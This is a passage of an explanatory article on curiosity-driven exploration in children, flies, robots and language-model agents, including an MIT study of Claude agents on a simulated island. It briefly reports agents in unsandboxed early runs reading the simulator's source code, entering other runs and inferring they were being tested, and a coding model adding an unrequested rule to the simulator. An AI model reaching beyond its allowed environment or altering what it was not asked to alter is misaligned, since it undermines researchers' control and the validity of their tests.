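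Empowerment could correlate with progress because people seek control and this helps them explore, or because progress creates control. A player who makes a pickaxe can then mine stone, which raises the empowerment score whatever the player's reason for making it. The inventory is part of the state, so each new tool also creates new states and can raise entropy. Some correlation with achievements is therefore built into both measures.

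Simpler experiments give more direct evidence about motive. Lidayan and colleagues cite a study by Brändle and colleagues in which adults playing a game about combining elements preferred to create elements that opened up more combinations later. In *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, 2025), both children and adults were sensitive to how controllable and how variable an outcome was when they intervened to learn about causes. An equivalent test in *Crafter* could distinguish players who want variety from those who want control by offering a choice between an area with many new sights and one with fewer sights but more to control.

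Players' self-talk may also reveal their motives. Children in the *Crafter* study talked to themselves about twice as much as adults, at roughly 16 words a minute compared with 8. They stated a goal, such as wanting to get the tree, in 21% of their utterances, compared with 10% for adults. Children who stated goals in a larger share of their utterances also tended to earn more achievements per episode on average, with a correlation of 0.80. Asking questions showed no such link. However, only ten children spoke enough for this analysis, and a standard calculation gives a 95% interval of about 0.34 to 0.95 for the correlation. Setting goals may help children explore, or children who are keen to explore may talk more about their goals.

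Another approach is to study curiosity in people first and then build similar mechanisms into an artificial system. Bownds (2026), in *Curiosity shapes brain-like architectures and functions*, quotes the abstract of a study in which Poli and colleagues tested curiosity-driven exploration in 275 infants aged 8 to 15 months. They then gave similar mechanisms to neural networks that chose what to practise from 20 cognitive tasks under constraints modelled on the brain. Together, the mechanisms and constraints were enough to produce a range of biological and cognitive phenomena. Such a result can show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce these phenomena, but other mechanisms might produce them too.

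### Predicting a fly's next turn

Brain recordings can also test an account of animal behaviour. Kutscher and colleagues compared the turning habits of simulated and real fruit flies, and also compared activity in the simulated flies' networks with activity in real flies' brains. The brain recordings, made by Brezovec and colleagues, came from nine flies walking on a ball in darkness. Activity in the inferior posterior slope, a small brain region, gave some indication 8 to 15 seconds before a turn of whether the fly would go left or right.

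Kutscher and colleagues trained a statistical classifier to predict the direction of each turn from this activity, and trained similar classifiers on the agents' networks. For comparison, they also predicted turns from the fly's forward and turning speeds over the same seven seconds. The table shows the accuracy for the flies and for agents trained with the two intrinsic rewards that came closest to them, compared with 50% for guessing.

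| | From brain or network activity | From movement alone |
|---|---|---|
| Real flies | 66.5% | 60.5% |
| DIAYN (skill discovery) | 82.1% | 74.7% |
| Never Give Up | 65.4% | 66.3% |

DIAYN's turns were easier to predict than the flies', but the ratio between the two accuracies was about 1.10 for both. From this and the spread of turning biases, the researchers concluded that skill discovery best explained the flies' behaviour among the 20 rewards they tested. They suggest that each fly may follow one fairly fixed strategy, and that strategies differ between flies so that the population explores more.

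Two results weaken the comparison. Raw signals from the simulated body, such as joint angles, predicted DIAYN's turns with 79.1% accuracy, only three percentage points below the network's activity. For Never Give Up, the raw signals predicted turns better than the network's activity did. The activity may therefore mostly reflect the fly's current posture and movement, and contain little that resembles a plan.

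The classifiers may also have learned to recognise individuals. One fly turned left 140 times and right twice, while another turned left 27 times and right 543 times. A classifier that could tell these two apart could predict 96% of their turns correctly by always choosing each fly's usual direction, even with no information about the upcoming turn. The researchers pooled the turns of all nine flies and tested the classifier on individual turns rather than on unseen flies, so the test doesn't rule this out. DIAYN might benefit in the same way, because its network receives a code for the current skill and different skills favour different directions.

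Brezovec and colleagues attributed part of the flies' biases to small asymmetries in how each fly was mounted on the ball. If they are right, part of the variety that DIAYN matched came from the equipment rather than the flies' habits. To see how much of the resemblance remains, researchers could train several DIAYN agents with different seeds and record each fly in more than one mounting.

### A robot that learned commands

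Researchers can also check whether an agent's abilities develop in the same order as a child's. In *Curiosity-driven development of action and language in robots through self-exploration*, Tinker, Doya and Tani (2026) taught simulated robots to follow commands such as "push left red pillar". No children took part, so the researchers compared the robots with patterns that psychologists had already described.

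Each robot resembled a small truck crane, with two wheels, a jointed arm, touch sensors and a camera of 16 by 16 pixels. Six verbs, six colours and five shapes made 180 possible commands. The robots trained on 60 of these and took tests on the other 120. Their reward had three parts:

total reward = task reward + curiosity + randomness of movement

The robot earned the task reward by carrying out the command. Curiosity measured how much each new observation changed the internal estimates of the robot's world model. A simulated tutor also named any goal the robot reached, even if it was not the one in the command.

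Tinker and colleagues found that after 60,000 rounds of training, robots with curiosity about all their senses, including the tutor's voice, carried out 85.1% of the unfamiliar commands. Robots without curiosity carried out 41%. With twice as much training, the robots without curiosity reached 80.8%, so curiosity mainly made learning faster. OIST's *Curious robots mimic how children can learn to understand language* reports Tinker's view that curiosity halved the time the robots needed to reach what looked like real comprehension. The results support the claim about time, but following short commands about two objects is a narrow test of understanding.

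Curiosity about the tutor's voice probably helped in this set-up because the tutor spoke only when the robot reached a goal from the list. The reward for hearing something unexpected therefore encouraged the robot to try goals nobody had asked for, and each time it succeeded, it heard the right words for what it had done. The tutor's comments directed a general curiosity reward towards what the tests measured.

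The robots' development resembled children's in two ways. They first learned the commands they had practised and only later handled new combinations, just as young children often use a verb in a few fixed phrases before applying it more widely. The researchers then swapped the meanings of two commands to create exceptions, like irregular verbs. In nine of ten robots, success on the exceptions rose, fell and rose again. Children learning English show a similar pattern when they say "went", then "goed", then "went" again.

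The second resemblance is weak evidence that children learn through curiosity. Tinker and colleagues point out that earlier neural-network models of verb learning produced the same U-shaped curve without exploring, by learning from their errors on given examples. Across ten robots with different seeds, final success on the exceptions also ranged from 5% to 90%, so the average of 51% is a poor guide to how well any one robot learned them.

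Vocabulary size also appeared to matter. With only four verbs, four colours and three shapes, success on unfamiliar commands fell to 29%. But those robots trained on only 16 of 48 commands, compared with 60 for the larger vocabulary, so the drop may be due to the smaller vocabulary, the fewer examples, or both. The researchers also watched videos of the robots partway through training and saw behaviour that looked like play, in which the robots moved around without carrying out the command. They did not count how often this happened or compare it with children's play.

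## What do language-model agents do when left to explore?

Most of the agents described so far started with little or no knowledge of the world and learned from their own experience. A language model starts with a great deal of knowledge because it was trained to continue text from a vast amount of human writing. To make one into an agent, engineers connect it to a program that turns its text into actions, such as computer commands or robot movements.

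Researchers use the term "curiosity" for three ways of making these agents explore. Some add a curiosity bonus during training. Others let the model choose its own experience and then train it on the results. Still others tell an already trained model to be curious, which need not involve an intrinsic reward or any change to the model's weights.

### Bonuses for unlikely answers

Many language models learn to reason by practising on questions with checkable answers. The model writes several answers to each question, a program marks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The model may then settle on a few ways of answering. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) cites evidence that diversity can fall during training and adds a curiosity reward to counter this.

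The intrinsic rewards used in games are hard to apply to language models. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) points out that visit counts don't suit the large range of outputs a language model can produce. Prediction-error curiosity and random network distillation (RND) can handle a large range, but they need extra networks, which make large models more complicated to train. Several newer methods therefore use numbers the language model already produces.

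*CDE* (2025) uses *perplexity*, which measures how unlikely the model itself considered the answer it wrote:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p(token))

A token is a word or part of a word, and p(token) is the probability the model gave it. If every token had a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, and if every token had a probability of 0.1, it is 10. The method turns this into a curiosity score B, which is higher for more surprising answers, and limits the bonus:

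bonus = the smaller of α × B and |task reward| / κ

Here α (alpha) scales the score and κ (kappa) sets the limit. Suppose κ is 4, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1, so the bonus can't exceed 0.25. If α × B is 0.1 for a routine answer and 0.4 for an unusual one, the totals are:

| | Routine answer | Unusual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.1 | 1.25 |
| Wrong | −0.9 | −0.75 |

Training therefore favours unusual correct answers most and discourages confident mistakes most. Without the limit, the model could earn a high reward by writing improbable nonsense.

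*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) argues that judging novelty by the current model weakens the incentive for diversity as training goes on, because the model's probabilities change as it learns. Its method instead judges novelty with a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. It gives a novelty bonus only to correct answers, and compares each one only with other correct answers to the same question. An unusual solution can therefore keep earning a bonus after the model has learned it, as long as the other correct answers are more conventional. In the paper's experiments, models recovered diverse reasoning when they moved from puzzles to mathematics, and the paper reports that the bonus preserved this recovery.

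The frozen-copy method also measures surprise differently, averaging only the most surprising tokens, because its answers are about 25,000 tokens long and most of those tokens are predictable. Suppose two answers differ only at 50 important tokens, which have an average surprise of 5 in one answer and 1 in the other. Averaged over the whole answer, the difference is only 0.008, but it is 4 if the method averages just those 50 tokens. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, by contrast, adds a penalty to stop a few very improbable tokens from dominating the reward. Such tokens may mark a new line of reasoning or just odd wording.

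### Bonuses for unusual representations

*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* proposes a bonus that depends less directly on wording. While a language model writes, its last layer produces a list of numbers for each token. The method averages these lists over the answer to get a single list, h, which serves as a rough summary of the answer. In its standard form, the bonus is

bonus = hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h

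where the matrix Σ (sigma) records how much the answers to a question vary in each direction. A direction that many answers share has a large value in Σ, so an answer in that direction earns little.

Suppose a model writes ten answers, each summarised by two numbers. Nine answers have the summary (1, 0) and one has (0, 1). If Σ is the sum of the answers' contributions plus 1 in each direction, its values are 10 and 2. Each of the nine similar answers then gets 1/10, and the other answer gets 1/2.

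*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) uses this bonus for tasks with no simple way to check an answer. It rescales the bonuses for each question to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then multiplies them by 0.1. In the example, the unusual answer gains 0.3 and the others lose about 0.03 each. The rescaling gives the most unusual answer a clear advantage even when all the answers are quite similar.

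These bonuses encourage a model to answer a given question in more varied ways, but they don't let it choose the question. A model that has learned five ways to solve an equation may still not tend to explore when it isn't given a problem.

### Training on experience the model chose

The company Induction Labs let a model choose what to explore in a computer terminal. Its "intrinsic discovery" method produced up to five times more diverse states, according to IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026). Induction Labs used the resulting experience to train a world model of the terminal, with no human-supervised data in that stage. The trained model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a terminal benchmark that it had not trained on.

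This suggests that self-chosen experience can be useful training data. But the comparison is between a model trained specifically on terminals and a general-purpose one, so it does not show that self-chosen experience is better than experience from tasks set by people. Testing that would require training two copies of the same model, one on each kind of experience, with equal amounts of data. The fivefold figure is also a maximum, and it depends on what counts as a different state. If changing a file name counts as a new state, an agent can reach thousands of states by repeatedly renaming one file.

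Other methods give the model less choice. The Decoder's *Meta and Ohio State unveil Early Experience as a new training method* describes agents that try alternatives to the actions in expert demonstrations and train on the results. They need no external reward, but the demonstrations determine where they start exploring.

In *ECHO*, Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues at Microsoft train agents on the terminal's responses as well as on success at assigned tasks. If an agent tries to open a file that doesn't exist, the attempt earns no task reward, but the error message still contains information about how the terminal works. Standard training methods ignore such messages. An agent trained with ECHO learns from them, although it doesn't choose its own tasks.

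### Thirteen agents on an island

In October 2026, researchers at MIT published the most detailed study so far of an already trained language model left to explore. *Is this machine playing?* describes 13 agents, all called Eko, that each spent 30 hours on a simulated island. Each agent was Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.7 running in the coding assistant Claude Code. The model's weights did not change during the study, and no program computed an intrinsic reward.

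The island had twelve cubes, a rock, a ring and platforms of different heights, including a tall one called the Spire. An agent received written descriptions of its surroundings and could move, jump, stop, and pick up, place or throw objects. The researchers left the agents to discover that throwing the rock hard enough produced extra cubes.

The agents' instructions described Eko as curious, easily bored and fond of exploring, but set no task. Each session opened with the message "Begin". Whenever an agent stopped, the system automatically prompted it to continue doing whatever it wanted. Every hour, the system restored the island and cleared the agent's conversation, keeping only the files the agent had written. These included one file for events and another for knowledge and techniques, so an agent could carry what it learned into the next session only as text.

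In early runs without a secure sandbox, some agents read the island's source code or wandered into other runs. Others worked out from nearby folder names that they were in an experiment and began writing notes about what it might be testing. The researchers then isolated each agent from the internet, the other runs and the source code.

### How the agents spent their time

The researchers watched recordings and drew up an ethogram with 25 labels in five categories: building, climbing, ground patterns, sport and experiments. A language model then used it to label the recordings, with separate categories for resting and for working on files. A behaviour had to last at least five minutes to get its own entry.

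Agent 9 did something from every category. It got onto the Spire in its second hour by standing on the rock and two cubes, and in the third it discovered that throwing the rock produced more cubes. It spent most of the fourth hour spelling its name. After throwing the ring into the sea, it built a heart as a memorial, and later it used the ring as a basketball hoop and the cubes as bowling pins. In hour 13 it tested whether jumping while throwing a cube makes the cube go higher. From hour 15 onwards it mostly laid out a different pattern on the ground each hour, such as a sundial, a star or the constellation Orion.

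The researchers argue that such behaviour meets several criteria for play. Agents made up unnecessary rules, returned to activities in new forms, used objects in make-believe and changed or dropped their own goals. One agent built a monument, surrounded it with eight cubes and tried to hop all the way round without touching the ground. These criteria describe behaviour, so meeting them does not show that an agent enjoyed anything.

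Agent 10 is an unusual example of an agent correcting itself. It wrote a program to juggle two cubes, recorded ten successful cycles and built a monument to celebrate. It then tried 50 cycles, and the program reported success in 2.4 seconds. But a thrown cube takes about 2.6 seconds to come back down, and the agent realised the program had mostly been grabbing each cube again just after releasing it. It cancelled its record and tried again under stricter rules.

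### How identical starts diverged

All 13 agents began with the same model, files and island, but they did very different things. Eight reached the Spire, one in its second hour and another in its last. Three climbed a column of cubes, and the other five used the rock as a step. Only four agents built a tower of at least ten cubes.

Agent 12 spent most of its time drawing with the cubes and the ring, and never stood on a raised platform. It made a figure in each of 25 consecutive sessions. At the start of a session, it read the list of shapes it had already made, then chose a new one, such as a butterfly, an anchor or a sailboat.

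Agent 12's notes help to explain this. It had recorded as "verified" that a jump lifted it only about two centimetres, and concluded that climbing was a dead end. Other agents found that they could get onto platforms by jumping and moving at the same time. Agent 12 read its mistaken note at the start of every session, so it had little reason to try again. This resembles the hot stove effect, in which one bad early result makes an agent avoid an option permanently.

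Small chance differences probably started the divergence. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, and an agent's notes can preserve the effects of an early choice for the rest of the run. Unlike networks trained from different seeds, which have different weights, these agents differed only in their files.

Agent 12's avoidance of platforms has some features of a behavioural trait. It lasted 30 hours, set the agent apart from the other 12 and continued in later tests with assigned goals. The avoidance doesn't show that the agent was unable to climb, because the same model climbed regularly when it had different notes.

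### What the agents had learned

To test whether the 30 hours had taught the agents anything useful, the researchers gave each one a fresh island and an hour to achieve a goal. They compared the results with those of 13 agents that had the same model and instructions but empty memory files. The four goals were to build as many five-cube towers as possible, put objects on the Spire, build the tallest tower, and throw a cube onto the Spire quickly without climbing a platform.

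| Result | After 30 hours | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that built more than two five-cube towers | 8 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Most five-cube towers built by one agent | 16 | 6 |
| Average number of objects put on the Spire | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| Agents that failed to throw a cube onto the Spire | 3 of 13 | More than half |
| Tallest tower | Similar | Similar |

The island's twelve cubes are enough for only two five-cube towers, so building more requires extra cubes from the rock. Nearly all the experienced agents had learned this during their 30 hours, but the others had to learn it during the test. One of them built two towers, declared the goal met and went exploring. It then discovered that the rock supplied cubes and completed three more towers.

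If experience made no difference, there would be about a 4% chance of a gap as large as eight agents against two, according to a standard statistical test. The experiment doesn't show that free exploration teaches more than assigned tasks do, because the comparison agents had no earlier experience. A third group that had spent 30 hours on assigned tasks would help settle this.

### Removing a skill by editing a file

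The researchers then deleted every mention of one piece of knowledge from an agent's memory files and compared the edited agent with the original. Each version attempted each goal five times.

With its notes on getting cubes from the rock deleted, agent 2 built two towers instead of six, but its results on the other goals did not change significantly. Without its notes on throwing while jumping, agent 1 took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to get a cube onto the Spire. But it put more objects on the Spire when that was the goal, probably because it went back to placing them by hand, which is slower but more reliable.

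In their 30 hours, six agents discovered that a cube thrown during a jump goes higher. The researchers hadn't known about this rule, which a coding model had added without being asked while writing the simulator.

Notes can also make an agent worse at a task. Two experienced agents built towers only four cubes high, lower than any built by an inexperienced agent. Agent 7, one of the weakest tower builders, had written in its notes that placing cubes was an unreliable way to stack them and that throwing worked better. When the researchers deleted this false belief, it built significantly taller towers. Agents rarely deleted anything from their files, although they were instructed to correct disproved beliefs immediately.

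These edits are the study's best evidence about causes because only the notes changed, while the model and the island stayed the same. But they cover the histories of only three agents, chosen by the researchers. The five attempts show how reliably an edit affects one agent, but they don't show how often similar edits would affect other agents.

### Without the curiosity text, and with other models

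The researchers also ran five agents with much shorter instructions that did not describe Eko as curious, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities. With only five agents, the comparison could have missed a moderate effect, but the description was evidently not necessary for varied behaviour.

Changing the model had a larger effect. Five agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five using Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 received the full instructions, including the curiosity text, and both groups did a much narrower range of things. Only one GPT-5.5 agent recorded building a tower, and no Kimi agent recorded making a ground pattern. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time resting or working on their files than the Claude agents did.

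Each company's model ran in that company's coding assistant, with its standard instructions and tools, so the differences between models may come partly from the assistants.

### Personalities in three sentences

A written description had more effect in *PEPA* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which gave a robot dog one of five personalities, each described in three sentences. A language model turned the description into goals and an intrinsic reward, for example by making rest more rewarding for a lazy robot. At the end of each day, the language model read a record of what had happened and adjusted the goals and the reward. A smaller network, trained to copy a language model's decisions, chose the actions. Unlike the MIT agents, PEPA uses an intrinsic reward and a trained network.

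The real robot used lifts and stairs in an office building, but the personality tests took place in a simulator. Liu and colleagues put each personality in the same three situations ten times. In the first, the robot was at home in a good mood with plenty of battery. In the second, it received a command to explore when its battery was low. In the third, someone asked it for affection. The table shows how often the robot chose certain actions.

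| Personality | Rested at home | Explored on command | Gave affection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Playful | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| Curious | 40% | 80% | 100% |
| Working | 80% | 60% | 100% |
| Cautious | 80% | 60% (includes stopping to think) | 100% |

The robots' choices differed most at home. The situation was the same each time, so the differences must come from the personalities or from chance. Some choices don't fit the labels. The curious robot never explored at home, but rested, stopped to think or expressed a positive emotion, while the playful robot explored half the time. Liu and colleagues say the lazy robot consistently put rest first, but it obeyed the command to explore in all ten trials, even with a low battery. With so few trials, a difference between 60% and 80% is only two choices and could easily be chance.

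Experience also changed how the personalities behaved. On the first day, all five robots ran out of battery. After two rounds of daily adjustments, they all lasted the full 24 hours. The lazy robot's share of rest rose from 14.5% to 49.8%, which fits its description better. But the playful robot's share of exploration fell from 29.2% to 17.1% as its goals put more weight on saving energy.

The study shows that a designer can give robots different tendencies by describing them differently. To find out whether robots develop habits of their own, researchers would have to describe several robots with the same three sentences and measure how consistently they differ.

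### Instructions, training or the judge?

PEPA's results don't necessarily conflict with those of the MIT study, because the two tested different changes. Liu and colleagues compared contrasting descriptions, while the MIT researchers only removed the curiosity text, which made no clear difference. Telling Eko that it was lazy and disliked exploring would be a closer test of how much the description matters.

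Even with the shorter instructions, agents in the MIT study still received other encouragement. Their memory files included advice to mark untested ideas as hypotheses and note what would confirm or refute them, which may have prompted some of the experiments. The automatic message to continue probably mattered too, because an agent that stopped would otherwise have done nothing more. Even with this message, agents in longer sessions became less active after a few hours and often got stuck in idle loops, so the researchers introduced the hourly reset. Without the messages and the reset, the agents might have spent most of the 30 hours idling instead of doing varied activities.

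The program around a model can strongly affect how it explores. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, tested models on games that come with no rules or stated goal. The score compares how many actions a model needs with how many people need on their first try. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% by itself and 95.35% with a program that made it write each game's rules as code, test them and plan with them. The weights were the same, but the program also gave the model a second attempt at games where it scored below 80 and kept the better result.

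Instructions can't fully explain the behaviour, since models with the same instructions behaved differently on the island. Three of Anthropic's models also differed. Over ten hours, Opus 4.7's total play score was about five times that of Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Training may have given Opus a stronger tendency to play, or Opus may have been better at completing the activities it started, which would also raise its total.

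Many of the activities probably came from training on human writing, where basketball, bowling, Orion and Christmas trees are all common. The MIT researchers argue that memorised examples can't fully explain the behaviour, because the island was new and the agents discovered things there that helped them later. That is a good argument that the agents learned, but it doesn't explain why they chose to bowl. An agent could learn new facts about an unfamiliar rock while taking the idea of bowling with it from human culture.

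Language models also produced much of the evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled the recordings of agents that ran on the same model, and Claude Opus 5 rated how playful they were. Both models read the agents' own comments as well as their actions. When an agent answered the automatic messages with a single full stop, for example, the label was "resting", partly because agents often described such pauses as deliberate breaks. Someone who saw only the actions might have called it inactivity.

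The researchers did not tell the judge which of Anthropic's models it was rating, and they instructed it not to count speech or notes as play without a visible action. But the list of each agent's activities came from its memory files, which can be wrong, as the juggling record was for a time. Results such as the number of towers and the agents' positions avoid this problem because they come from the simulator.

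Relying on memory files could also exaggerate the differences between companies' models, because the GPT-5.5 agents wrote less in theirs and may have left out things they did. But the session recordings, which don't depend on those files, also show these agents acting less in the world, so incomplete notes are unlikely to explain the whole difference.
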